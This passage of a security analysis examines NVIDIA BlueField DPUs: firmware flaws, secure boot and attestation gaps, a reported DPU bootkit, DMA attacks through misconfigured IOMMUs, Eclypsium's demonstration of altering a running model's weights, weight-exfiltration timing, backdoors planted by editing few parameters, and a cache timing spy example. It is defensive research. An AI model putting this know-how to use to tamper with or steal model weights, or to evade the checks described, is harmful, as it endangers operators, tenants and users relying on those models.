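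Attackers also have little public material to work from. NVIDIA found the virtio-net flaw itself, and its acknowledgements page credits no outside researcher with any of the five. The page does credit ByteDance's security team with CVE-2025-23257, a flaw in NVIDIA's DOCA software from the September 2025 notice. Outside researchers often publish detailed accounts of their findings, and sometimes working attack code. Without either, an attacker would have to work out the details by comparing old and new firmware, which takes skill but is a well-known technique.

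The lack of outside credits may also mean that few independent researchers examine this firmware. That would make the number of disclosed flaws a poor guide to how many exist.

NVIDIA warns that its risk assessments are averages across many kinds of installation, so an operator still has to work out which flaws an attacker could reach at its own site. A cloud that rents out VMs should probably update its network firmware first, because any customer with a VF could try the command-interface flaws. A bare-metal provider has to worry as much about CVE-2025-23299, despite its medium rating. An AI company that runs only its own software on its own servers has no hostile tenants, so its most urgent job may be to change the BMC passwords and restrict who can reach the management network.

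## How can an operator know what software the card is running?

An operator's two main tools are secure boot and attestation. Secure boot stops the card from starting software that lacks a trusted signature, and attestation gives the operator signed evidence of which firmware started. An attacker who gets onto the card will usually want to keep their access after a restart. Secure boot should make this difficult, and the operator should be able to detect it through attestation.

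### From ROM to Linux

Software that an attacker could have changed can't be trusted to check other software, so the checks have to start from code that can't be changed. On BlueField, they start from a small program in ROM, memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory.

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains the first check. NVIDIA signs the early firmware with a private key. The matching public key sits outside the chip, so an attacker who could write to the card's storage might replace both the firmware and the key. To prevent this, the chip stores a hash of the correct key in fuses, which are switches that can change only once. The ROM code hashes the key it finds and uses that key to check the firmware's signature only if the hash matches the one in the fuses.

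Each stage then checks the next one before starting it. If a check fails, the card stops or enters a special state. The usual order with NVIDIA's Ubuntu software is:

| Stage | What it does | Who signs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BL1 | Starts from ROM and checks BL2 | Nobody, because it is part of the chip |
| BL2 | Tests the card's memory and loads UEFI | NVIDIA |
| BL31 | Stays active beneath the operating system | NVIDIA |
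| UEFI | Sets up storage and PCIe, then looks for an operating system | NVIDIA |
| Shim | Acts as a small first boot loader for Linux | Microsoft |
| GRUB and the Linux kernel | Load and run the operating system | Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, or NVIDIA |
| Kernel drivers | Operate the hardware | Canonical or NVIDIA |
| Ordinary programs, such as Open vSwitch | Apply the operator's rules | Nobody |

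The last row matters for isolation because secure boot covers the kernel and its drivers but not the programs that run on top or their configuration. A card can therefore pass every check and still run a router that sends RED's packets to BLUE.

### Why the card trusts Microsoft

UEFI keeps one list of certificates it trusts and another of software it must refuse even if the signature is valid. Two higher-ranking keys, the platform key and the key exchange key, control changes to both lists. According to NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*, the card ships with NVIDIA certificates for all of these purposes, plus a Microsoft certificate in the trusted list.

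The card has the Microsoft certificate because it runs Ubuntu. Linux distributors commonly ask Microsoft to sign their first boot loader, since almost every PC already trusts Microsoft's key, and BlueField uses the same arrangement because it runs a standard version of Linux. According to the security chapter of NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*, a card with secure boot enabled can't start Ubuntu if the certificate is missing or corrupted. The chapter's typical list of trusted certificates also includes one from VMware and one from Canonical.

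But NVIDIA acknowledges that the certificate generally allows any other suitable loader signed by Microsoft, although a table on the same page describes the default setup as running only NVIDIA's files.

ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 old shims, signed by Microsoft, with known flaws that let an attacker run untrusted code during start-up. An attacker can bring a copy to any machine that trusts the certificate "Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011", even if the victim never installed one. ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft added them to the list of refused software on 9 June.

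BlueField trusts that same certificate, but its Arm cores can't run a loader built for x86 processors, so the 11 shims would threaten it only if at least one has an Arm version. Someone could still find a flawed Arm loader later, and the operator would then have to update the list of refused software on every card.

### What an operator gains and takes on with its own keys

An operator can avoid this dependence by replacing the certificates in UEFI with its own. It can then remove Microsoft's certificate and decide alone which loaders and kernels may start. NVIDIA describes two less thorough options as well:

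| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask Microsoft to sign the operator's loader | Needs no console access to the cards | Takes time, and the operator still depends on Microsoft |
| Add the operator's key to shim | Easy | Covers only custom kernels and drivers, and needs a console session on each card |
| Put the operator's keys in UEFI | Gives the operator control over everything UEFI starts | Takes the most work and expertise |

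An operator that installs its own keys in UEFI has to sign every kernel and loader it uses, including each security update. If it uses NVIDIA's drivers, it also has to keep NVIDIA's certificate or sign the drivers itself. The operator has to turn UEFI secure boot off temporarily to install the keys for the first time, so a mistake could leave some cards unprotected.

The private key then becomes a target. NVIDIA's tools can pack new certificates into a signed "capsule", a file that the card processes when it restarts. A capsule can also delete the platform key, which turns off UEFI secure boot. In NVIDIA's examples, the key that signs these capsules can also sign software. Anyone who stole it could sign malware or turn off secure boot on every card that trusts the key.

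The operator's keys also don't cover the start of the boot chain. The fuses still hold the hash of NVIDIA's public key, so the operator has to rely on NVIDIA for all firmware up to and including UEFI.

### What "GA Secured" proves

Each BlueField card has a lifecycle state. According to NVIDIA, "GA Secured" means secure boot is enabled, and all BlueField-3 cards and all new BlueField-2 cards are in this state. Some older BlueField-2 cards are in a non-secured state, and their owners apparently can't convert them.

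"Secure boot" here means the checks that start from the fuses. UEFI secure boot, which checks the operating system's loader, is a separate setting. A start-up log in NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* shows a card with its lifecycle as "GA Secured" and UEFI secure boot as "disabled". Such a card would refuse altered early firmware but would start an unsigned Linux kernel.

An operator therefore has to check both. NVIDIA's instructions use commands run in the card's own Linux. These are enough to find a configuration mistake, but a rootkit could make both commands return the expected output.

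### How the chain weakens in practice

Anyone who can open the card's UEFI menu can turn off UEFI secure boot by clearing one checkbox and restarting. NVIDIA advises against this in production. The menu's password provides little protection if the operator has kept the default.

The menu can also add trusted certificates, a function that NVIDIA describes as for "a physically present user". On a BlueField card, anyone who has the menu password and a remote console connection seems to count as physically present.

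NVIDIA's *BIOS Secure Boot Configuration* describes commands, sent over the network to the card's BMC, that turn off UEFI secure boot or add a certificate. Certificate changes take effect at the next restart. NVIDIA requires a signature on any new certificate, which may stop an attacker who has only the BMC password from adding one. If an attacker did add one, it would be harder to notice than disabled secure boot, because the card would still report secure boot as enabled.

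An update can break the chain even without an attacker. In its known issues for version 4.12.0 of the card's software, dated 5 August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), NVIDIA reports that UEFI's trusted certificates disappear after an update and tells operators to reinstall them.

Losing the certificates should make the card refuse to start Linux, so this fault cuts off service without letting malware in. The danger is that during the repair, an engineer with hundreds of servers offline could get them working again by turning UEFI secure boot off, and might never turn it back on. NVIDIA offers a safer method that leaves secure boot on. The operator prepares a software image containing the missing Microsoft certificate and stores it on the card's BMC, which can then load the image into the Arm system. One image can serve every card with the same configuration, but the operator has to prepare it before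 anything goes wrong.

A card with secure boot off could also miss later fixes to the firmware that performs the checks. NVIDIA reported in version 4.10.0 that the standard Linux update tool does not upgrade this early Arm firmware while secure boot is disabled.

### The first known DPU bootkit

Lyakhov and Michael, of the firmware security company Eclypsium, demonstrated a bypass of UEFI secure boot on a BlueField-3 in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the CanSecWest security conference in 2026. They used the bypass to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, then launched a DMA attack from the card against the host.

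A bootkit is malware that runs during start-up, before the operating system has full control. On a DPU, it can alter the Arm system's kernel while the kernel is loading so that the kernel hides the malware, whereas ordinary malware has to hide from a kernel that is already running. The operator's switch, router and intrusion detection would then run on a system that the attacker controls. Zero-trust mode wouldn't help, because it restricts only the host.

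How serious the bypass is depends mainly on the access an attacker needs first, which Lyakhov and Michael do not specify in their public abstract:

- If the attacker needs root on the Arm system, they can already change the operator's rules. The bootkit would let them stay after a restart and make them harder to find.
- If a host administrator can use the bypass through RShim, a bare-metal tenant could leave the bootkit behind for the next tenant. Zero-trust mode would block this as long as the operator had disabled RShim.
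- If the attacker needs to handle the card, the main risk is tampering before delivery or during repair.

The researchers presumably found a flaw in the checks themselves, since turning the setting off in the UEFI menu would hardly count as a bypass. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public slides, no CVE number and no announcement of a fix from NVIDIA. In the August 2026 version of its acknowledgements page, NVIDIA credits neither Eclypsium nor the two speakers with finding any flaw. This suggests that the bypass has no CVE, but NVIDIA may still have fixed it, since it fixed the command-interface flaws long before disclosing them.

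The DMA attack also depends on unpublished conditions, especially how the researchers configured the host's IOMMU. Eclypsium has since worked with NVIDIA on a demonstration of how compromised infrastructure could affect an AI model's reasoning. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced the demonstration.

### Signed evidence from the card

Secure boot produces no proof that an operator can examine elsewhere. Attestation does, and it works in three steps.

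First, the operator's checking program, called a verifier, requests evidence from the card. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how it can do this remotely through the card's BMC. The exchange uses the standard SPDM protocol, which lets the verifier include a fresh random number in its request so that an attacker can't replay an answer from before the card was compromised.

Second, the chip returns a signed set of measurements, most of them hashes. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the signing key belongs to the last of six linked certificates. The first three come with the card's software image. NVIDIA installs the fourth in write-protected memory during production. The chip's hardware and its most privileged code create the last two at every start-up, and these also contain hashes of the code that controls the process. The operator's Linux is not involved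 in signing, so malware there can't simply forge the result.

Third, the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* shows that NVIDIA supplies references for only some of them:

| What the chip measures | Reference value from NVIDIA? |
| --- | --- |
| Firmware of the PSC, the chip's security controller | Yes |
| Firmware of the network engine | Yes |
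| Firmware of the Arm system | Yes |
| Measurement version and device identity | Yes |
| Rollback counters, which help to block old firmware | No |
| Security settings of the network engine, Arm system and PSC | No |

NVIDIA (2026) tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. These include measurements of security settings, even though NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* describes the reference list as covering the measurements that affect a device's security. NVIDIA probably can't publish reference values for these settings because the correct values differ from card to card. Instead of ignoring them, an operator could more usefully record each card's values at installation and investigate any unexplained change, provided that the card was clean at the time of recording.

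NVIDIA says it both vouches for the device and supplies the reference values. If the card's measurements match those values, the card started genuine NVIDIA firmware, which may still have flaws. Each reference file covers a particular product and firmware release, according to *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a page on the IETF wiki. An attacker who installed an old, vulnerable release could therefore produce measurements that match NVIDIA's file for that release. To catch this, the verifier must also require a recent version.

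Operators may not have had much time to use any of this on BlueField-3. In April 2025, only ConnectX-7 had references in the format NVIDIA now uses for its network cards. In an earlier edition of *BlueField-3 Measurements*, from 2026, NVIDIA still promised support "in a future release". It has since dropped that line, but operators should confirm that their firmware returns these measurements before relying on them.

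### Would attestation expose the bootkit?

The answer depends on what the attacker changed and when the chip measured it:

| What the attacker changed | Would a comparison with NVIDIA's references reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| PSC firmware in storage | Yes, if trustworthy code measured it before it ran |
| Arm firmware in storage | Probably |
| UEFI settings, including trusted certificates | Probably not |
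| Shim, GRUB or the Linux kernel | No |
| Open vSwitch, HBN or other programs | No |
| Code in memory, after its measurement | No |

If the bootkit changes the UEFI firmware in the card's storage, the Arm firmware's hash should differ from NVIDIA's reference, and the verifier should reject the card. This assumes that "ARM firmware" includes UEFI, which NVIDIA doesn't specify in its list of measurements.

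Suppose UEFI is genuine but has a flaw that lets it start an unsigned loader. The chip measures the genuine firmware and gets the correct hash. UEFI then starts an attacker's unsigned loader, which alters the Linux kernel. Every measurement that has a reference value still matches, so the verifier accepts a card that the attacker controls.

The second case fits the phrase "UEFI secure boot bypass" better, because UEFI secure boot decides what UEFI may start. The attestation NVIDIA documents for BlueField-3 would therefore probably miss Eclypsium's bootkit. This is an inference, because Eclypsium hasn't published which component it changed.

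A measurement of the right component can still be wrong or out of date. If malware already controls the measuring code, it can report the hash of a clean file instead of its own. If malware arrives after the measurement by exploiting a running program, the hash still matches the file but no longer describes what is in memory. Requesting fresh evidence doesn't solve the second problem, because the random number sent with the request proves only that the signature is new.

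### Measuring the boot loader and Linux

A trusted platform module (TPM), a component that many servers already have, could extend the evidence to later stages. A TPM has registers that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. When a new measurement *m* arrives, the TPM replaces the register's old value *R* with

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values together. If UEFI measures the loader and the loader measures the kernel, the final value depends on both, and on their order. A malicious loader that takes control later can't undo the measurement UEFI made of it. It can still lie about the kernel, but the verifier would already have the loader's hash as a warning.

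NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE* describes an optional firmware TPM for BlueField-3. The TPM runs on the Arm cores in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from Linux. In version 3.0.0 of its documentation, NVIDIA supports it only on Ubuntu 22.04 and Oracle Linux. NVIDIA says the operator must also enable OP-TEE in the UEFI menu. The TPM's protected storage needs a key from the factory, and the start-up log in NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide comes from a card without that key.

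Even with a TPM, each start-up stage would have to record a hash of the next, and the operator would need its own reference values for every approved loader and kernel. The result would still depend on UEFI, because a bootkit that took over UEFI before the loader was measured could record the hash of a clean loader and start a different one.

An operator who can't rule out a bootkit can reinstall the card's software through its BMC. Reinstalling should remove malware from the boot loader and Linux, but it may leave altered UEFI settings in place. According to NVIDIA's *Upgrading Boot Software*, the card keeps UEFI's stored variables in a separate memory chip. If those include a certificate that an attacker added, the attacker's next loader could pass secure boot. The operator should therefore also compare the card's trusted certificates with a known-good list after reinstalling.

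## What can an attacker who controls the DPU do to the server and its models?

An attacker who controls a DPU can interfere with the server's network traffic and any drives the card provides, and may be able to read and change everything in the server's memory. Encryption can protect the traffic and drives, but the server usually keeps the keys in memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can undo most of the encryption. The settings that keep the card out of the server's memory therefore matter more than any other defence.

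The attacker in this section fully controls a BlueField-3's Arm system and network engine, perhaps through a bootkit like the one Lyakhov and Michael built.

### Network traffic

At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, NVIDIA described the DPU as owning the tenant's data path, according to ServeTheHome. An attacker who takes over the card controls that path and can copy, alter, drop or redirect packets. They can also delete the operator's rules.

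Encryption between the programs at each end removes much of the attacker's power over network traffic. If a user sends a question to an AI service over HTTPS and the server itself decrypts it, the attacker sees only encrypted data, and the server rejects anything they alter. The attacker can still record which machines communicate, when and how much, and can cut the server off from the network.

Sending the user to a fake server should also fail, because the fake server lacks the right certificate. But certificate authorities often check that an applicant controls a web address by connecting to the server there. An attacker who controls that server's traffic might pass this check and get a genuine certificate. Public logs record new certificates, so an operator who checks them could discover the attacker's certificate.

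Encryption doesn't protect data from the card if the card does the encrypting. NVIDIA's product brief for BlueField-2 (2020) lists hardware for IPsec and TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Using this hardware saves the host work, but the card then holds the keys and handles the unencrypted data. Many services decrypt HTTPS at a separate machine near the edge of the data centre and send requests onward unencrypted. In either case, the attacker could add a hidden instruction to one user's prompt, or rewrite the reply, without touching the model.

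A compromised card also threatens other servers. In the RED and BLUE example, an attacker on a RED server's card could send packets into BLUE's network by writing BLUE's number in the unsigned VXLAN header. They could also attract traffic meant for a BLUE server by announcing to the other cards that its address lies behind the compromised card. The operator could set the physical switches to reject such packets and announcements, but the switches would then need a record of which card belongs to which tenant.

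### Drives and other devices

BlueField can present itself to the host as a storage drive, a feature NVIDIA calls SNAP. The host requests a block of data through its ordinary driver for NVMe, the standard type of solid-state drive. Software on the card fetches the block from a storage server elsewhere in the data centre and returns it as if it came from a local drive.

When the DPU presents a drive to the host, an attacker who controls the DPU can change the data the host reads from it. If the host boots from such a drive, the attacker could supply altered programs. Secure boot on the host should catch a changed boot loader or kernel, but it normally doesn't check ordinary programs. The attacker could also supply altered model weights.

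BlueField-2 can encrypt data on the card before it goes to storage. This protects the data from someone who steals a drive or breaks into the storage server, but an attacker who controls the card can still read it unencrypted. If the host encrypts the data itself, the attacker gets only ciphertext.

Even if the host encrypts its disk, the attacker can corrupt the data, because the usual encryption method, XTS, doesn't detect changes. If the attacker alters a 16-byte unit of ciphertext, the host decrypts it to 16 random bytes and reports no error. For a model stored at two bytes per weight, that scrambles eight weights. The attacker could ruin a model this way but couldn't choose its new weights. They could also restore an old copy of a block, perhaps one that holds a program with a flaw the tenant has since fixed.

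A signature on the model file closes this gap, provided the host checks it after the file has passed through the card, using a program that the attacker could not have replaced. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signatures to confirm that a model file matches the one its developer published.

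The attacker could also attack the host's drivers. Driver programmers often assume that the device behaves correctly, so a malformed reply from a fake drive might trigger a flaw in the kernel. Neither encryption nor limits on DMA would prevent this, because the driver reads the reply from a buffer that the card is allowed to use.

### Host memory

An attacker who can reach all of the host's memory by DMA effectively controls the host. They can read encryption keys, passwords and users' prompts. They can also write to memory to give one of their own programs administrator rights or change the kernel's code while it runs.

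An attacker first has to work out what the bytes in the server's memory mean. If the card runs DOCA Argus, they would probably find the map of kernel data structures that Argus uses to do this.

Most of a running model's weights are in GPU memory, which is harder for the card to reach. Network cards can transfer data directly to and from a GPU once the host's software has arranged it, and AI clusters rely on this for speed. It is less clear whether software on the Arm cores can start such transfers by itself. *Can the DPU Arm Directly Access GPU Memory on the Same Host?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports finding no clear example or official guide for doing this. An attacker who controls the host's kernel may not need this method, because they also control the GPU's driver and can make it copy data to or from the GPU.

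The DPU isn't the only device in a server with this kind of access. HD Moore's slides on management controllers, *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, cover ways to read host memory from a server's BMC. On HPE's controllers, a driver supports full reading and writing. On the older of two common ASPEED chips, DMA works only with 32-bit addresses, which cover 4 GB, a small part of an AI server's memory. The newer chip handles 64-bit addresses. Moore describes DMA on both as "tricky" and notes that the host's IOMMU can make a difference.

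### Eclypsium's demonstration

Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how an attacker could use a server's hardware to change an AI model's answers. Eclypsium described the demonstration in *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, published on 29 October 2026. CNN had early access to the research, and Scripps News carried CNN's account.

Researchers attacked an NVIDIA computing platform and remotely tampered with the weights of a model running on it. In one test, they greatly increased the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model told a user who asked for advice about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

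The attacker generally needs network access to the DPU or a BMC. Eclypsium points to the BMC flaws that Moore disclosed as a way in. Some of the server's security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The minute presumably covers only this last stage, since breaking into the management network could take much longer.

CNN doesn't name the model or the exact platform, or specify which protections have to be off. The IOMMU is the obvious candidate because it is designed to stop DMA attacks. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, called these attacks fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack.

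CNN's account also leaves open whether the researchers changed the weights in host memory or in GPU memory. "The machine's memory" suggests the host's, and there are at least three ways the attack could have worked:

| Where the attacker makes the change | When it would affect the model | Would a strict IOMMU stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy of the weights in host memory | When the host next loads that copy into the GPU, or at once if the model runs from host memory | Yes, unless the card is allowed to use that memory |
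| The host's GPU driver or the program that runs the model | As soon as the altered code changes the weights in the GPU | Yes |
| GPU memory, directly from the card | At once | Only if the server sends transfers between devices through the IOMMU |

The last row matters because devices on the same PCIe switch can sometimes exchange data without involving the host's processor or its IOMMU. An operator who protected only host memory could leave the GPU exposed.

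NVIDIA and Eclypsium both say that protections against the attack exist. An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that strong memory access protections can block it, and that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know about. Eclypsium says the protections' effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used", and that it has been working with NVIDIA to make sure they are effective. It is unclear how many AI servers run with those protections off, and CNN reports no figure from either company.

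Both outside experts CNN consulted found the work credible. FitzPatrick saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo, of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, called it "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure" and agreed that the solutions have to start deeper in the system. Their comments support NVIDIA's point that the technique is old. The demonstration's new result is that an attacker can use the technique to steer a model towards a chosen answer, which takes more skill than crashing the model.

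The attack could do more harm in software development than in conversation. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could make a model weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe software component. A programmer might accept such code, and the flaw would remain after the operator repaired the server.

Geller also describes the host as the easiest target. An attacker who already has root there can change the model without going through the DPU. Attacking through the DPU is useful to an intruder who has reached the management network but not the host, or who wants to avoid the host's security software.

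### How an IOMMU stops the card

An IOMMU controls each device's access to memory through a separate table for that device. When the host's network driver prepares a buffer, the operating system picks an address for the card to use and records it in the card's table, along with the buffer's real location and whether the card may read, write or both. The card's DMA request includes that address and the card's PCIe identity. The IOMMU uses the identity to find the card's table, then looks up the address. If an entry permits the access, the IOMMU substitutes the real location and lets the request through. Otherwise it blocks the request and records a fault.

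Malicious software on the card can send any request, but it can't add entries to the table, because the table is in host memory that the card has no entry for. Strict settings limit the attacker to the card's own buffers.

An IOMMU can fail to provide this protection in several ways:

| Condition | What the attacker can reach |
| --- | --- |
| The IOMMU is off | All of the host's memory |
| Passthrough mode | All of the host's memory |
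| The host is starting up and has not yet set up the IOMMU | All of the host's memory, until the IOMMU starts |
| The host lets the card mark requests as already translated | Potentially all of the host's memory |
| The table covers more memory than the card needs | Whatever else the extra entries cover |

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two attacks that give an intruder on a GPU full control of the host's memory. Both need the IOMMU to be disabled, which the article describes as the default in BIOS settings. The GPUs are from NVIDIA's older Ampere generation and the attacks don't involve a DPU, but a server with the IOMMU disabled would be just as open to a hostile network card.

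NVIDIA told Eclypsium that strong memory protections block the attack, but its own Argus guide tells operators to use passthrough mode. An attacker who took over a card set up that way could stop the intrusion detector and use its access to the host's memory.

**Early boot.** Until the server's firmware or operating system sets up the IOMMU, any device capable of DMA can reach all of physical memory, including keys left over from the previous session, according to the security site Secure Blink. It can also overwrite start-up code to install persistent malware. Good firmware closes this gap by setting up the IOMMU early. In December 2025, however, researchers disclosed a firmware flaw that allowed DMA attacks during early boot on some ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI motherboards, according to the security company Aviatrix. Those makers are best known for PC boards, so this is weak evidence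 about AI servers.

A DPU is well placed to exploit such a gap. An ordinary malicious device has to start quickly enough to attack the host before the IOMMU is ready, but a BlueField card can keep running while the host restarts, so an attacker on the card could wait for the next restart.

IOMMU entries can give the card access to more memory than it needs, or for longer than it needs. An IOMMU usually works in pages of 4 kilobytes, so if a packet buffer takes up half a page, the card can also reach whatever the kernel has put in the other half. To save time, Linux may also wait a few milliseconds before removing an entry that the card no longer needs, and by then the kernel may have reused the page for something else.

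RDMA exposes much more of the server's memory to the card. A program that uses RDMA typically registers large areas of memory and leaves them registered, because registration is slow. If a server loads its model over RDMA, those areas may contain the weights. A strict IOMMU would still keep the attacker from accessing the kernel and the keys, but it would not protect this copy of the model, because the card needs access to those areas to transfer data.

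A bare-metal tenant can choose strict settings, but a tenant with an ordinary VM depends on the provider's virtualization software and can't check what the provider chose.

### What confidential computing adds

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory, so an attacker on the card can't read it even if the provider's software has misconfigured the IOMMU. Current designs also aim to block or detect writes from outside the VM, so that the attacker can't change the memory undetected.

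For AI, the protection has to extend to the GPU. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, hosted by Anthropic, explains that running a model requires direct access to its inputs and weights, so some chip has to work on them unencrypted. On NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, data crossing the PCIe link is encrypted with AES-GCM, according to dotmagazine (2026). Unlike XTS, AES-GCM also detects changes to the data. The GPU produces its own attestation report, signed with an identity built into the chip, and the tenant can check the report through an NVIDIA service.

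Together these let a model's owner run it on servers that other people control. The owner stores the weights encrypted and sends them through the DPU still encrypted. Before releasing the key, the owner's key server checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU. The VM then decrypts the weights inside its private memory and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link. An attacker on the DPU could copy everything that passes through the card and still not have a usable model.

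NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also claims, in general terms, that someone with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre should be unable to see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory through normal control of the platform. If that is true, Eclypsium's attack should fail against a correctly configured confidential VM, because the attacker would find no readable weights to change.

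NVIDIA also says that confidential computing doesn't protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, side channels, physical attacks, or whoever controls the release of keys. The tenant still depends on the operator to keep the service running, so an attacker on the DPU can shut the model down.

The card can also still access some of the VM's memory, because a confidential VM usually sets aside a shared area for its network card and copies packets in and out of it. An attacker on the DPU can read and change that area, so the VM has to encrypt its traffic before copying it there. The extra copying and encryption slow network traffic, especially RDMA, which gets its speed from avoiding such copies.

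A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential VM avoid the copying by giving an attested device direct access to its private memory. If that device were a DPU, the VM would again have to trust the card, and its protection would depend on the card's attestation. NVIDIA's reference measurements for BlueField-3 don't cover the card's Linux kernel.

Confidential computing of this type protects VMs, so a bare-metal tenant doesn't get its protection automatically. They would have to set up a confidential VM on the rented server and run the model inside it.

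### Changing a model and stealing it

Changing a model's behaviour may require altering only a few bytes and doesn't require moving any data off the server, whereas stealing the model requires getting nearly all of its weights out of the data centre.

Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated an extreme case with GPUHammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses parts of a GPU's memory until electrical interference changes a nearby bit. The university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes how they flipped a single bit in the exponent of one model weight on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

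One bit can do this because it can change a number's scale. A common 16-bit format stores the scale in five exponent bits, and flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. That value can then outweigh the others in every calculation that uses it. An attacker with DMA can write any value directly, without electrical interference.

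Operators would soon withdraw a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time. Altering only one kind of answer is harder, but it may still require changing few parameters. Help Net Security reports that, in an experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. They altered a built-in memory that only some newer models have, so the figure may not apply to others. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, 0.02% would be 200 megabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry in 4 milliseconds.

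The time needed to steal a whole model follows from its size. For *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, over a link that carries *R* bits per second, the copying time is

*t* = 8*Nb* / *R*.

| Model | Size | At 400 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 2.8 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 20 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
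| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 40 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The 400-gigabit column is for a copy at the full speed of a BlueField-3's network port. With 16 lanes, the card's PCIe 5 link can carry about 500 gigabits per second, so reading host memory needn't slow the copy down. But the copy would be slower in practice, because the port also carries the server's normal traffic, the receiving machine has to keep up, and the data centre's connection to the outside may have much less capacity to spare. If a large model is spread over several servers, one card reaches only part of it. The last column matches the speed of the card's separate management port, which an attacker might prefer if nobody monitors it.

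The attacker can't easily hide a large model on the card and send it out slowly. A BlueField-3 has up to 32 GB of memory and a 128 GB drive, so a trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit, though a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter might.

An attacker on the DPU can remove the card's limits on where the weights go and how fast, and can silence any alarm the card would raise. The remaining checks have to be outside the card. A physical switch can cap and count a server's outgoing traffic, and an operator could compare that count with what the card reports. The attacker may not need DMA to get the weights, because if a server loads them over the network unencrypted, they pass through the card in readable form.

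State intelligence services have the strongest reasons to try, and Eclypsium told CNN that China, Russia and the United States could all carry out an attack like the one it demonstrated. A stolen model would work without the developer's supervision and without some of its safety measures. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a December 2026 article based on reporting by the Financial Times, new assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels that the research institute RAND designed for protecting model weights. A former US national security official told the newspaper that the third level is well below what a company needs against a capable state attacker. The article mentions no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

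Counting traffic can't reveal a changed model. Checking the model file's signature won't either, because the file in storage is still correct and only the copy in memory differs. Restarting the server and reloading the weights would remove the change, but an attacker who still controlled the DPU could make it again in under a minute.

Testing the model's answers would probably expose broad damage but miss a narrow change. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, and the model leaked a project's credentials only when a particular trigger was present. To find such a change, the operator would have to compare the weights in GPU memory with a known-good copy, using software the attacker can't reach from the DPU.

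## Can tenants who share a card spy on or slow each other?

Tenants who share a card can slow each other down, as researchers have shown on a BlueField-3. Spying is harder. The best-documented attacks on NVIDIA's network cards reveal which data someone is using but not what it contains, and the published demonstrations used older ConnectX cards.

The attacker here is an ordinary tenant with a VM or container who never takes over the card. All the tenants' work passes through the same hardware, so one tenant's activity can change how quickly the card serves another.

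### What tenants share

| Shared part | What it does | How one tenant can affect another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address-translation cache | Holds recently used entries from the tables that convert RDMA addresses to physical ones | One tenant's requests push out another's entries |
| Connection and permission caches | Hold the state of RDMA connections and the access rules for registered memory | One tenant's requests push out another's entries |
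| Processing units | Carry out reads, writes and other requests | One tenant's complex requests delay another's simple ones |
| PCIe link | Carries data and instructions between card and host | Messages of an awkward size waste its capacity |
| Accelerators | Encrypt, compress or search data | One tenant's job waits behind another's |
| The Arm system's caches, memory and internal bus | Serve the programs that run on the card | One busy program slows the others |

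A tenant with a virtual function (VF) uses the first four directly. The last two matter mainly if tenants run their own programs on the card, or if the operator's software on the card does work for tenants.

Manufacturers could give each tenant a separate part of each cache, but tenants who needed little space would leave some of theirs unused. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) describes the shared cache in RDMA cards as a choice of speed and low cost over security.

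### A small timing example

Before an RDMA card can read a block of the host's memory, it has to find the block's physical address in a page table. The card keeps recently used entries in its own fast memory. It has to fetch any other entry from the host over PCIe, which takes longer.

Suppose several clinics read patient records from one server by RDMA. A read takes 2 microseconds if the card has the right entry and 3 if it doesn't. (These are round numbers for illustration.) A spy at one clinic wants to know when another clinic looks up a certain patient:

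1. The spy reads many other pages, until the card drops the entry for the patient's page to make room.
2. The spy waits briefly.
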